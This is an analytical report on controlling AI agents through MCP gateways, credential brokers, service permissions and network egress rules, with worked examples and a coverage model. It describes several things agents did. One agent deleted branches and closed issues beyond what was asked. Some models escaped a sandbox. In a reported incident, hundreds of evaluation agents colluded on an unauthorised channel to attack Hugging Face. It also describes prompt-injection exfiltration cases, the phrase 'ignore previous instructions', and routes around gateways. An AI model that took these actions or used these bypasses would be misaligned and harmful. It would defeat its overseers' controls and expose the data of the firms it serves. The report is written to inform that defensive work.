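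The maintainers conclude more generally that a proposed label is a contract if it is useful only when true, and they want the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime to enforce it. The `onBehalfOf` field in the sample audit record would probably count as a contract under this test, because a false entry could send an investigator to the wrong firm. Advocates of mandatory records could cite the two routing headers, which are also useful only when true and which the maintainers require servers to check. That check compares a header with the body of the same request, and a server has nothing comparable for checking a claim about which customer started the job.

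### Checking each call before it runs

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source example of the gateway approach. It sits between an MCP client and its servers and decides whether to allow each tool call based on the agent, the tool and the arguments. It was in public preview as of April 2026.

A draft specification, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), sets the order of the checks. Suppose firm B's sales agent asks to issue a refund:

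1. The gateway looks for the tool on a list of forbidden tools, and refuses the call if it finds it there.
2. If firm B has a list of permitted tools, the gateway refuses anything that isn't on it.
3. If refunds are on the list of sensitive tools, the gateway asks for approval. It blocks the call if the answer is no, if the answer is still pending, or if firm B never set up a way to ask.
4. The gateway checks whether the agent has used up its allowance of calls.

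The gateway sends the call to the server only after these steps. It writes an audit entry for every outcome and refuses the call if any component has an error. It also scans the server's reply for leaked credentials, personal data and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The scan will miss some attacks because an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid a known phrase, but a gateway that reads only request headers cannot catch any.

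The default for tools is less cautious. The lists of permitted and forbidden tools both start out empty, and when the permitted list is empty, the gateway permits every tool that isn't forbidden. The careless developer at firm B who installed the gateway and never configured it would get a log but almost no restrictions.

To show why such checks are needed, Microsoft tested a model that had only written safety instructions to follow. The test used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate, and found a violation rate of 26.67%. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45. The test was small and internal, Microsoft makes the toolkit it presents as the alternative, and the post gives no figure for the same prompts with the toolkit running. The result supports the modest claim that a written instruction isn't a security boundary, but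 it doesn't show how many attacks the toolkit stops.

The toolkit also works with ordinary web interfaces and with messages between agents, whereas a rule in MCP would not cover A2A. A2A has no `Mcp-` headers, so firm B would need separate rules for enquiries from firm A.

### MoonPay's deployment

The most detailed account of a gateway in use is *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, which the Agentic AI Foundation published in September 2026. It covers MoonPay, a payments company with more than 30 million customers, and was written jointly by MoonPay and Speakeasy, the company that sold it the system. It is a customer story, so Speakeasy had an incentive to present the system favorably.

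MoonPay's security team started with controls in the web browser. Employees then began connecting AI assistants directly to email, calendars and internal systems through MCP, and the browser controls couldn't monitor those connections. The team had no reliable list of the MCP servers in use and no record of what agents did through them. After a 30-day trial, MoonPay put its connections behind Speakeasy's gateway, linked it to the company's identity provider, and set it to block unapproved servers by default. The two companies report more than 200 servers under governance and more than 60,000 agent sessions across more than 5,000 connections.

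These figures show that a company can run a gateway at this scale. The log covers what passes through Speakeasy's system, but the account gives no total for MoonPay's agent activity, so the figures don't show what share goes through the gateway. The account also doesn't report how many calls the system blocked, how many of those were false alarms, or whether it stopped an attack.

A gateway can handle a change in the standard for everyone behind it, which helps the case for a thin protocol. When MCP changed its preferred method for registering clients, Speakeasy moved MoonPay's deployment to the new method, and according to the account nobody at MoonPay had to plan the migration.

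MoonPay's logs include employees' prompts, which an MCP tool call doesn't normally contain. The account also describes extending observation into the AI tools themselves. MoonPay's visibility therefore seems to come partly from inside the applications, so a firm that installed only a gateway for MCP traffic would probably see less.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

A gateway has no effect on traffic that doesn't go through it. If a developer at firm B starts a local server as a subprocess, its messages stay on her laptop, and the gateway never applies the rule about `execute_sql`. The messages also lack the headers that the rule depends on, because local clients of this kind may ignore `x-mcp-header`.

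The maintainers' roadmap includes sending HTTP over the local connection, which would narrow part of this gap because local and remote servers would use the same format. Firm B could then apply the same rule on each laptop as in its central gateway, but it would still have to install a small program on every laptop to do so.

Some agents can also do damage without MCP. The maintainers say that a single hidden instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether that access came through MCP or was built into the application. Microsoft rates its own toolkit's coverage of unregistered MCP servers as only partial. To make the gateway unavoidable, a firm has to use credentials and network controls to block every other route.

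### Allowed calls that add up to harm

Even a gateway that receives every call can approve each step of a harmful plan. For example, firm B requires a manager's approval for orders above €10,000, but an agent could place two orders of €6,000 each without it. A check on the daily total would catch this, but someone would have to anticipate the problem first.

Data theft is harder to catch. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". If a customer's enquiry contains hidden instructions, the sales agent might read it, look up the customer list and send a reply with the list attached. Each of these calls is part of its normal work. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit doesn't yet connect individually permitted calls into sequences, and has put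 this on its roadmap.

A gateway can detect the pattern better than any one server because it handles calls to all the servers behind it. It could mark an agent as exposed once it has read outside content, and from then on require approval for anything that sends data out. To do this, it must identify which calls belong to the same piece of work. The July revision made single requests easier to judge but gave gateways little help in judging a series of them. MCP no longer has session IDs, the trace identifier is optional, and one access token may cover hundreds of unrelated enquiries.

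The stricter rule would also be awkward for firm B, whose sales agent has to read messages from strangers, consult private records and reply. The agent would be marked as exposed from the first enquiry of the day, and a person would then have to approve every quotation it sent.

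## The case for enforcing at credentials, tools and networks instead

A gateway also has no effect on an agent that contacts the stock database directly, in the database's own format. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?* summarises a 2026 talk in which Nick Cooper of OpenAI placed MCP near the top of a stack that runs from electrical signals up through TCP and HTTP. Each layer adds structure, but the layers below remain available, so an agent that can run code doesn't need MCP to make a request.

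People who hold the third view therefore want the checks done by whoever can make an action impossible, however the agent phrases its request. At firm B, the database's owner decides what each account may read, the issuer of credentials decides who gets them, and the operator of the machines and network decides what the agent can connect to. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bases its guidance on the assumption that an agent could use any permission it has. Under that assumption, firm B has to consider how much damage the sales agent could do, as well as what its job requires.

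Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives some evidence for such caution. Users approved about 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, its coding agent, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they saw more prompts. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts, though all of them used the same prompt, so this isn't a general failure rate. Because the instructions came from a legitimate user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's files and outgoing connections work in such a case.

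### Credentials that the agent never holds

An agent can't leak or misuse a password that it has no way to read. A credential broker is a program outside the agent's environment that keeps the real credentials and adds them to permitted requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI Agent Gateway*, describes an open-source gateway from the company Tuskira that also works as a broker. With it, firm B's stock query would go as follows:

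1. The sales agent sends the tool call with a key that works only at the broker.
2. The broker checks the key, then checks whether the agent's profile permits `query_stock`.
3. If it doesn't, the broker logs the refusal and returns an error, and the database never receives the request.
4. If it does, the broker takes the real credential from an encrypted store, attaches it and forwards the call.

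A thief who copies the agent's settings gets only the broker key, which can be used only for what its profile allows. Firm B has to attach that profile itself, because the caller can choose one if the key has none.

The real credential should also be narrow. AWS lets a customer set permissions at several levels, and a request succeeds only if every level allows it. Firm B's levels might look like this:

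```text
role for the sales agent        read stock, read customers, delete records
ceiling set by security staff   read stock, read customers
policy for this one tool call   read stock

allowed on this call            read stock
```

The ceiling matters most when developers are careless. AWS notes that developers often let a coding assistant use their own administrator role, because they choose its credentials in a settings file. A ceiling on the agent's role works without their cooperation and still limits the role if a developer later adds permissions to it.

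Short credential lifetimes give only limited protection against a misbehaving agent. AWS's sample code requests credentials that last an hour, and AWS also warns that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential stays useful, but a misbehaving agent could do most of its damage well before its credentials expire.

Some services also don't offer narrow enough permissions, or their users don't select them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a GitHub MCP server to which users granted blanket access. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private code repositories and publish the contents in public ones. A broker alone wouldn't have prevented this, because it attaches the credential to any call that its rules permit.

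### Checks inside the service

The service that carries out a request can refuse it whichever route it took. Firm B could use this to stop the `SELECT * FROM customers` query that a header-reading gateway lets through. It would create a database account for stock queries and give it one permission:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON stock TO stock_query_agent;
```

The database will now block that account from reading the customer table, whether the query comes through MCP, a script or a command line. Firm B could likewise put its €10,000 approval limit in the ordering system, which receives every order and can add up the day's total.

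AWS's own MCP servers add markers to the requests they pass to other AWS services, and customers can write rules that allow or deny requests with these markers. Callers can't forge the markers, because AWS adds them itself. Firm B could use such a rule to block deletions through MCP while its staff continue to delete records by hand. But a request that an agent sends directly to the service has no marker, so the rule wouldn't apply. If the agent's account had no right to delete, the service would reject the deletion whether or not it came through MCP.

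The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, recommends access controls at every service that an agent can reach. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) also favors single-purpose tools, such as one that runs a prepared database query instead of any query the model writes. Firm B would offer `query_stock` and drop `execute_sql`. This approach is less flexible, because every new kind of question needs a new tool.

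### An environment with one way out

The operator of the machine can remove the agent's other routes. In its deployment guidance for Claude Code, Anthropic describes running the agent in a container that has no network connection, only one channel to a proxy outside. The proxy holds the list of permitted destinations, adds credentials and logs the traffic. In a cloud, the operator can get the same effect with a private network and a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection except those to the proxy.

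If firm B runs its agent on Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, the rule could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: sales-agent-egress
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: sales-agent
  policyTypes:
    - Egress
  egress:
    - to:
        - podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              app: mcp-gateway
      ports:
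        - protocol: TCP
          port: 443
```

The rule applies to the sales agent's containers and allows outgoing connections only to the gateway. Kubernetes blocks all others, including DNS lookups, so the agent needs the gateway's IP address in its settings. The gateway must also carry the agent's traffic to its language model, which Tuskira's gateway can do.

Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, an engineer's account from July 2026, includes a sample policy described in a comment as allowing access only to the internal services that a server needs. The policy actually permits connections on port 443 to any address that begins with 10, which is about 16.8 million addresses. InfoQ also warns that some default Kubernetes installations don't enforce these policies.

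The container around the agent must also prevent it from escaping. *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (Liu, 2026) claims that nobody can circumvent limits that the operating system enforces. The Coalition for Secure AI advises against relying on containers as a strong security boundary. This more cautious advice seems right, because Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

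### The stock query with and without the block

Suppose firm B installs a gateway but leaves its agents' machines free to connect anywhere. The firm then blocks every outgoing connection from those machines except the one to the gateway.

| Case | Gateway alone | Gateway and blocked outward connections |
|---|---|---|
| A careless developer connects the agent to the database through a local server, with an administrator's password | The query succeeds, and the gateway has no record of it | The connection fails until she registers the server with the gateway, which keeps a log |
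| Firm B is honest, but its agent tries to copy the customer list to an outside address | The agent can query the database and send the list without using the gateway | Neither direct connection works, so any further attempt meets the gateway's rules and log |
| Firm B's owner is hostile and uses agents to collect payment details | He runs his agents without the gateway | He removes the block too, so nothing changes inside firm B |

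The developer could still run her agent on a laptop that firm B doesn't manage. To cover that case, firm B has to make the database accept connections only from servers behind the gateway.

With the block in place, the disobedient agent can no longer leak the customer list unrecorded and has to send it through the gateway, where a rule might catch it. The rule might still miss it, because the gateway has to let the sales agent's replies out and the list could be in one of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a related problem. Its proxy checked only whether a destination was on the approved list, and an outside party showed that files could be sent to an attacker's account at an approved service. Anthropic now regards approving a destination as permission to use everything the service offers. A new proxy reads the requests and allows only those with the environment's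 own token.

Blocking firm A's outward connections helps against the hostile owner. Suppose his sales agent replies to the bolt enquiry with hidden instructions to submit firm A's card details to a web page. If firm A had only a gateway, its purchasing agent could connect to that page directly. Blocking outward connections forces the agent to go through the gateway, and if a broker holds the card number, the agent has no number to submit. Firm A can't protect card details that it gives firm B on purpose, but a bank could, by taking payment without giving the seller the card number.

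### Layered defence beyond the gateway

InfoQ's article makes the broader case that no single checkpoint can secure MCP. Its author's team chose MCP for a system of several agents and looked, for each way it could fail, for the earliest point at which a check could be trusted. The article groups the answers into four layers:

| Layer | Example of a failure | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | A server runs part of a tool's arguments as a command | Safer code, with an automatic test before release |
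| Management | A testing tool accepts connections without authentication | Authentication and a separate network |
| Outbound trust | A server sends its own token to the wrong address | A list of permitted destinations and narrow tokens |
| Semantic integrity | A tool's definition changes after approval | A stored fingerprint of the definition, and review of changes |

InfoQ counted thirty reported MCP vulnerabilities from the first sixty days of 2026, of which thirteen fall under execution and six under management. A gateway that checks who may call which tool would do little against those nineteen. The count doesn't measure how often the vulnerabilities were exploited or how much harm they did.

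In the fourth layer, the gateway is more useful than the article's conclusion suggests. To detect a changed tool, firm B would compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's name, description and parameters when it approves a server. If the hash differs on a later connection, a program checks whether the edits are cosmetic or substantive and sends substantive ones to a person. InfoQ places this check at the gateway. The check covers only the tool's definition, so a server that changes its code but not the definition would pass. InfoQ therefore adds monitoring of where each server connects and how much data it moves.

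These layers add delay and maintenance work. In the InfoQ team's tests, a fresh isolated environment added 50 to 200 milliseconds to each tool call. Most of its servers connected to three to five internal services and one or two external ones, which kept the lists of permitted destinations manageable. Monitoring took two to three weeks of traffic to settle. Another firm's figures could be quite different, as InfoQ acknowledges for the monitoring period.

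The Coalition for Secure AI reached similar conclusions in January. Of the threats listed in its paper, seven are specific to MCP, eight take a different form in MCP, and nineteen are conventional. The last group includes stolen tokens and excessive permissions, for which security teams already have controls below the protocol. One of the paper's newer suggestions is attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the software that is running. A credential issuer could withhold a token from a server that isn't running the approved software. Attestation doesn't help if the approved software itself has a flaw.

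Liu describes an incident that shows why a firm's choice of layer matters. A developer asked an agent to clean up a code repository through an approved GitHub connection. The agent merged proposed changes, deleted branches, closed issues and destroyed work that the developer had never uploaded. Liu recommends both a gateway policy and a sandbox. The sandbox could have protected the files on the developer's machine, but the merges and closed issues happened at GitHub, so preventing them would have taken narrower GitHub permissions or a gateway rule.

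### What the lower layers can't read

Advocates of protocol-level checks reply that the lower layers see connections and permissions but little of what a request is for. Three records of the same stock query might read:

```text
network    10.4.2.17 to 10.4.8.3, port 5432, 3 KB
database   account stock_query_agent, SELECT on stock, 1 row
MCP call   query_stock, part "M8 steel bolt", quantity 40000
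```

The network record would look much the same if the agent had asked about screws. Even the MCP call doesn't include the reason for the query. The database record is fairly clear, and firm B could make it clearer by logging the full query. But firm B's email, payment and storage services each have their own log format and permission names. An investigator would have to learn all of them, and firm B would have to write each rule several times.

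MCP calls have one format across all these services. *Code Mode*, written by Varda and Pai for the network company Cloudflare, points out that an agent can use an MCP server even if neither developer has heard of the other's product. Ordinary interfaces each handle connection, authorisation and documentation a little differently. Varda and Pai also find network filters hard to write, because a supervisor may not know exactly which traffic a service needs. Cloudflare sells the alternative they propose, but Anthropic's guidance partly supports their argument. A tool outside the agent's environment receives a readable request and then contacts the service itself, so no proxy has to decrypt the traffic.

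Isolation can even reduce what a firm sees. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

MCP's uniformity also has limits. The NSA found that implementations vary widely in how they respond to messages, many have no authentication, and many keep poor logs or none. The shared format makes requests easy to read, but it doesn't ensure that anyone uses it or keeps copies of the requests.

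### Making the readable route compulsory

The two views are therefore partly compatible. The protocol puts requests in a form that a gateway can read, and the layer beneath it stops the agent from sending them any other way. Cooper's account of the layers also supports this, since he says each new layer brought standard patterns for observation and authentication that the one below lacked.

Varda and Pai describe a design that works this way. The agent gets a single tool, which runs code that the model writes. The code runs in a sandbox with no internet access and can reach the outside only by calling functions that represent the MCP servers the operator has connected. Each call goes to a supervisor program outside the sandbox, which sends an MCP request to the server and adds the access token itself, so the code never contains a key it could leak. The model can write any program, but each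 outside action becomes an MCP call that the supervisor can log or refuse.

AWS uses the same combination on the service side. It advises customers to have agents use MCP servers where possible, instead of contacting services directly, because of the markers and extra monitoring. It still relies on ordinary permissions for agents that contact services directly.

Inside a large firm, it is harder to force all MCP traffic through a gateway than to make that traffic readable. Microsoft recommends that its own teams put every remote MCP server behind a central gateway. It also issues short-lived tokens and uses firewall rules to limit outgoing connections to approved destinations. Microsoft claims "no blind spots", but says it is still working on automatically detecting unknown servers and blocking direct calls to them.

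## How much agent activity crosses the protocols, and how easily it can go around them

Microsoft still has to find the MCP servers that its own teams never registered, so even a company with a central gateway can't be sure how many of its agents' actions it sees. It lacks a figure for its coverage, the share of consequential agent actions that pass through an enforcement point.

The three views differ first on coverage, the share of agent activity that goes through MCP and A2A. If nearly all of it does, a rule in the standards or at a gateway will reach most of what agents do. If agents mostly use other routes, the database owner and the credential issuer are better placed to apply the rule. Companies published many figures about MCP during 2026, but almost all of them measure something other than this share.

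### Downloads, servers and calls

The largest figures are for SDK downloads. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol put them at close to half a billion a month across the main SDKs, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives over 400 million, a fourfold rise since the start of the year. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic was claiming more than 700 million, compared with roughly 90 million a year earlier.

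Each time a computer fetches a copy of the library, it counts as a download. Many build systems fetch a fresh copy whenever they test a change, so one busy team can produce hundreds of downloads a week from a single server. But a server that someone installed once in January may have handled a million calls since then. Although the totals are good evidence that developers are building with MCP, they are a poor measure of what agents do with it.

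Server counts have a similar problem. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. A count of public servers would include abandoned projects but leaves out every private server, and some of those are large. For example, the payments company Stripe has an internal server called Toolshed with nearly 500 tools that hundreds of its agents share, according to a March 2026 post by Sourcegraph, which sells code-search software.

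Tool calls are a better measure of agent activity because each one is an action. Datadog's *FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026) and the August shareholder letter from Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, report steep growth. Snowflake cites figures from Figma and Salesforce. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) adds figures from OpenAI and the hosting company Railway.

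| Company | What it counted | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | MCP tool calls | Fourfold in a quarter, more than 22-fold since the last quarter of 2025 |
| Atlassian | MCP calls | More than 400% in a quarter |
| Figma | Use of MCP to write to files | 75% in a quarter |
| Salesforce | Agents' use of its apps through MCP and command-line calls | Sixfold |
| OpenAI | MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users | 98-fold from January to August 2026 |
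| Railway | Daily MCP users | More than 500% from July to August 2026 |

None of these figures is a share of all agent actions, and most come without a starting level. If MCP calls had made up 0.1% of a service's requests at the end of 2025, the 22-fold rise would bring them to only about 2%, assuming that other requests stayed level. The few absolute numbers vary widely. Resend, which sends email for other companies' software, passed a million MCP calls in a month. Pinterest's agents made about 66,000 a month, according to @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese trade press article.

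Call counts are also hard to interpret. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a single request to ChatGPT, such as help preparing for a meeting, may trigger separate calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. Calls can therefore multiply without people giving agents any more work. Salesforce's figure combines MCP and command-line calls, and Atlassian's total of more than a million monthly users also includes both kinds of access. Such combined figures are a poor measure of how much agent activity passes through MCP, because the command line is one of the main ways around it.

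A tool owner also has trouble working out what share of agent requests come through MCP. Firm B's stock service can label requests that arrive over MCP, but an agent that uses the service's ordinary interface looks much like any other program, so firm B can't easily count all its agent requests.

### The nearest figures to a share

Neon, a company that hosts databases, has published something more useful. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026), an article on the API directory APIs.io, summarises the figures of Neon's Andre Landgraf. In October 2026, 28% of all function deployments at Neon came through its MCP server. (A function here is a small program that Neon runs for a customer.)

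Neon's 28% is MCP's share of all deployments, including those people made by hand. It shows only that MCP's share of agent deployments was somewhere between 28%, if agents made all the other deployments from the command line, and 100%, if people made them all by hand.

Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, has a figure with the same limitation. Honeycomb's director of AI strategy says in the Model Context Protocol's July announcement that agents make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries. Measuring coverage would instead require the share of agents' activity that went through the protocol.

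Neon's other figures support the case for protocol-level checks. From December 2025 to October 2026, calls to its MCP server grew 79-fold, against 21-fold for its command-line tool, and the server ended up with about twice as many daily users, even though Neon's written instructions for agents steer them towards the command line. Landgraf attributes MCP's lead to AI applications showing the model every tool on every connected server, whereas the model has to remember that a command-line tool exists. If he is right, agents will often use MCP, where their calls can be read, without a rule requiring it.

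Logging and enforcement at the protocol seem to work best in applications like ChatGPT and Claude Desktop, where people mostly connect services from a menu. Those two made 46% of the calls to Neon's server in October. The coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Cursor made 42%, but they usually have a command line they can use instead.

None of these companies measures the share of all agent actions that crosses the protocols, and none could do so alone, because each sees only its own service or application. The figures also leave out A2A, so its production traffic is unknown here. Many firms back A2A, but that doesn't show how many tasks agents hand over with it.

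### The same stock query by other routes

Firm B's sales agent could look up the bolts in any of these ways, and get the same answer:

```text
MCP tool call       query_stock {"part": "M8 steel bolt"}
direct interface    GET https://stock.firm-b.example/items?part=M8
command-line tool   stock find "M8 steel bolt"
agent's own code    for part in order: check_stock(part)
```

An MCP gateway can read only the first. The others are normal ways for software to work, and people choose them for normal reasons. Willison (2026), the programmer who described the lethal trifecta, gives an example on his blog. He wanted to change a rule on his website's firewall, so he connected Claude Code to the MCP server of Cloudflare, which runs the firewall. The server had no way to edit that rule, so he had the agent use Cloudflare's direct interface instead. A log of MCP traffic would show the agent's failed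 attempt to change the firewall but not its later success.

Command-line tools are popular because models can already use many of them. Willison gives the example of `gh`, GitHub's own tool, which every leading model learned to use from its training data. The tool typically runs under the developer's login, so GitHub's records may not show whether the developer or her agent took an action.

Code that the agent writes is harder to log usefully. In the talk that the Agentic AI Foundation summarises, Nick Cooper explained that models benefit from writing a program instead of making calls one at a time, because the model can set out a series of steps at once and the program can filter the results before the model reads them. A program that checks 500 parts might appear in the application's log as one command. Cloudflare's design avoids this by turning each of the program's outside actions back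 into an MCP call, but a plain script with network access doesn't.

Some routes around the protocols are built into the application. In September 2025 Willison described an attack on the office software Notion, demonstrated by the researcher Abi Raghuram. Hidden text in a PDF led Notion's agent to send private client data to an outside address through its built-in web-search feature. Notion also supported MCP, but the data would not have passed through a gateway on its MCP connections.

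Two agents can avoid A2A just as easily. If firm B writes both, they can exchange messages through a shared database table or a folder of files, in whatever format its developers like. A2A is most useful when neither side controls the other's software, as with firms A and B. Even then, the purchasing agent could send its enquiry by email.

### Perplexity's move and the replies to it

In March 2026, Denis Yarats, chief technology officer of the AI search company Perplexity, told its developer conference that the company was moving away from MCP internally, towards direct interfaces and command-line tools. According to Descope, which sells sign-in software, his reasons were that tool descriptions take up space in the model's context window and that authentication causes friction at scale. Cerebras' *The Debate of MCP vs. CLI Centers on Speed* (2026) notes that Perplexity published no official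 explanation afterwards, so these reasons come from accounts of the talk.

Tool descriptions take up room in the context window, the text that the model reads, even if it never uses the tools. In August 2025 Willison cited an estimate that GitHub's MCP server alone used 55,000 tokens, the small pieces of text into which a model's input is divided. That was almost a third of the space available to a typical coding agent. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, takes up almost no space until the agent runs it. Cerebras, which sells chips for running AI models and so has a commercial interest in complaints about speed, cites a range of 3 to 42 times as many tokens for MCP as for command-line tools.

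These numbers can change quickly. By October 2025, GitHub's server used 23,000 tokens, down from almost 50,000 at launch, according to another developer whom Willison quotes. In November 2025, Anthropic proposed that applications store tool definitions as files, which the agent would open only when it needed them. If such methods spread, the objection about space should weaken. They would matter less to a developer whose script already works and who sees no reason to add a server.

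The replies to Yarats ranged from agreement to exasperation. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote "MCP sucks honestly". Sourcegraph answered that the dozens of large companies it had spoken to in the previous three months all used MCP heavily. One of those customers had found that its agent used Jira's command-line tool poorly but did much better with MCP tools, whose descriptions state what each tool does and what input it takes. Sourcegraph offers its product both through MCP and as a command-line tool, so it had less reason than most to favour either. But its customers are mainly organisations with large codebases, and individual developers may well behave differently.

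Perplexity still maintains a public MCP server, according to Descope, and *Perplexity*, a setup guide from the expense-software company Ramp, explains how Perplexity's paying customers can add their own MCP connectors. A survey would therefore count Perplexity as supporting MCP, even though its own engineers had moved much of their work off the protocol. So the number of companies that support MCP is a poor guide to how much agent activity goes through it.

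The popular open-source agent OpenClaw deliberately left MCP out, according to Musing's forum post *MCP is dead, apparently*.

In a September 2026 comment, Willison sees almost no reason to use MCP with an agent that has a terminal and unrestricted internet access, since it can contact services directly. MCP becomes useful when the operator wants to limit which services the agent can reach, withhold keys from it, or have a good audit log. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to contain dangerous agents through the protocol, because the agents with the most freedom to act need MCP least. An operator who sets up an agent without restrictions has already decided against most of what MCP would offer.

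### Servers that nobody registered

An action can also cross MCP without the firm noticing, as it would through the local server that firm B's careless developer found online. Snowflake warns that security teams have no record of such servers, the credentials they hold or the systems they can reach. Snowflake has an interest in this warning because it sells a remedy, but MoonPay had the same problem before it installed its gateway. Datadog now sells a product that searches a firm's systems for custom agents, including ones the firm didn't know about.

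Large firms differ in how strictly they control MCP servers. Sourcegraph describes a customer with more than 2,000 developers that keeps an official registry of servers and monitors each developer's device for others, which it permits but tracks. Another customer, with more than 3,000 developers, lets any team build and release its own. Some heads of security told Sourcegraph they fear that tight control would create "black market" servers, which staff would run without the knowledge of the security and legal departments. That fear is plausible, and it complicates the case for strict gateways. The first firm gives up blocking unregistered servers, but it probably finds more of them than it would under a ban.

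Some servers have the opposite problem and are visible to everybody. Callahan (2026), in *The Protocol Underneath*, attributes two findings to security companies:

- Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers open to the network with no authentication or encryption, which left 1,402 tools available to anyone who connected.
- BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 servers and judged 36.7% of them potentially vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to an address of the attacker's choosing.

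Callahan's article reports the scans second-hand and gives little detail on how either company ran them, so the numbers may be unreliable. The 492 servers would be about 5% of the 10,000 public servers Anthropic counted, but that count wouldn't include private servers exposed by mistake. "Potentially vulnerable" also covers servers that nobody has successfully attacked. The findings do broadly match the NSA's observation that many implementations have no authentication.

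Both faults defeat a gateway even when the agent does nothing clever. If firm B's stock server has its own open address, a stranger can call `query_stock` there directly, bypassing firm B's gateway. With request forgery, the gateway may approve an ordinary call, and the server then contacts some other internal system on the attacker's behalf. The gateway's log would record the call accurately but omit the harmful request that followed.

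### The Hugging Face incident

The bypasses described so far come from convenience or neglect. A much more worrying case occurred in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated afterwards. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

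A duty to log A2A traffic would cover the messages on the board only if the agents used A2A to send them, and agents that set up their own channel don't need to follow a standard on it. An estimate of coverage that counts only the channels a firm knows about would leave such a board's traffic out of the total, and so come out too high.

The incident supports the third view less than one might expect, because these agents were already meant to be isolated, and that control beneath the protocols failed. OpenAI was also slow to notice, though it had every reason to want the records. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

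The incident shows that large numbers of agents can work together to go around an operator's controls, which rules out any plan that works only if they never try. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because these were very capable agents in an exercise about breaking into systems, while firm B's sales agent does more routine work.

### A simple model of coverage

Three separate losses determine how much a gateway catches:

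```text
coverage = share of agent actions that the protocols carry
         × share of that traffic that passes a gateway
         × share of those gateways that enforce a rule
```

With illustrative numbers, the share of actions that a gateway can block could be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. Of 1,000 actions, 600 use MCP or A2A, 300 of those pass through a gateway, and 240 of those pass through a gateway that can block them. Of the other 760, 400 don't use the protocols, 300 use them without a gateway, and 60 pass through a gateway that only keeps a log.

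In the model, coverage would rise from 0.24 to 0.30 if every gateway enforced its rules, to 0.40 if all agent actions used the protocols, and to 0.48 if all protocol traffic passed through a gateway, with each change made alone. Blocking all outward connections except those through a gateway could increase both protocol use and the share of protocol traffic that passes through a gateway, raising coverage to 0.8 if the block were perfect.

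The shares also affect one another. Suppose, as in the "black market" worry, that firm B makes every gateway enforce strict rules, and annoyed developers respond by moving a quarter of their protocol traffic to scripts. The first share falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and coverage becomes 0.45 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.225, slightly lower than before.

The last share is the most likely to mislead, because gateways differ in size. If eight gateways in ten enforce their rules but the other two carry half the traffic, the share should be 0.5 rather than 0.8, and coverage drops to 0.15. Software versions also affect this share. Of six coding agents that Neon's Landgraf tracks, only Claude Code uses the July 2026 version of MCP by default. A gateway with header-based rules should refuse requests in older versions, but a firm in a hurry may well let them through unchecked.

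Actions also differ in importance. If an agent makes 980 stock queries through the gateway and 20 payments from a script that bypasses it, coverage is 98% by count but zero for payments. The definition of coverage therefore includes only consequential actions, but someone has to decide which actions qualify.

### Why an average means little against an adversary

For careless operators, average coverage is a reasonable guide to how many mistakes the checks will catch. These operators don't choose a route in order to hide, so if coverage doubles, the checks should catch about twice as many of their mistakes. But one developer's mistakes aren't independent, because a developer who has set up an unlogged connection will use it every day. If she makes ten mistakes, either all of them pass through the gateway or none do. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 24%, compared with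 94% if each mistake had an independent 24% chance of meeting a check.

Even if the checks covered 95% of agent activity, an agent trying to avoid them would send a customer list out through the other 5%. Security against such an agent therefore depends on the least guarded route it can find.

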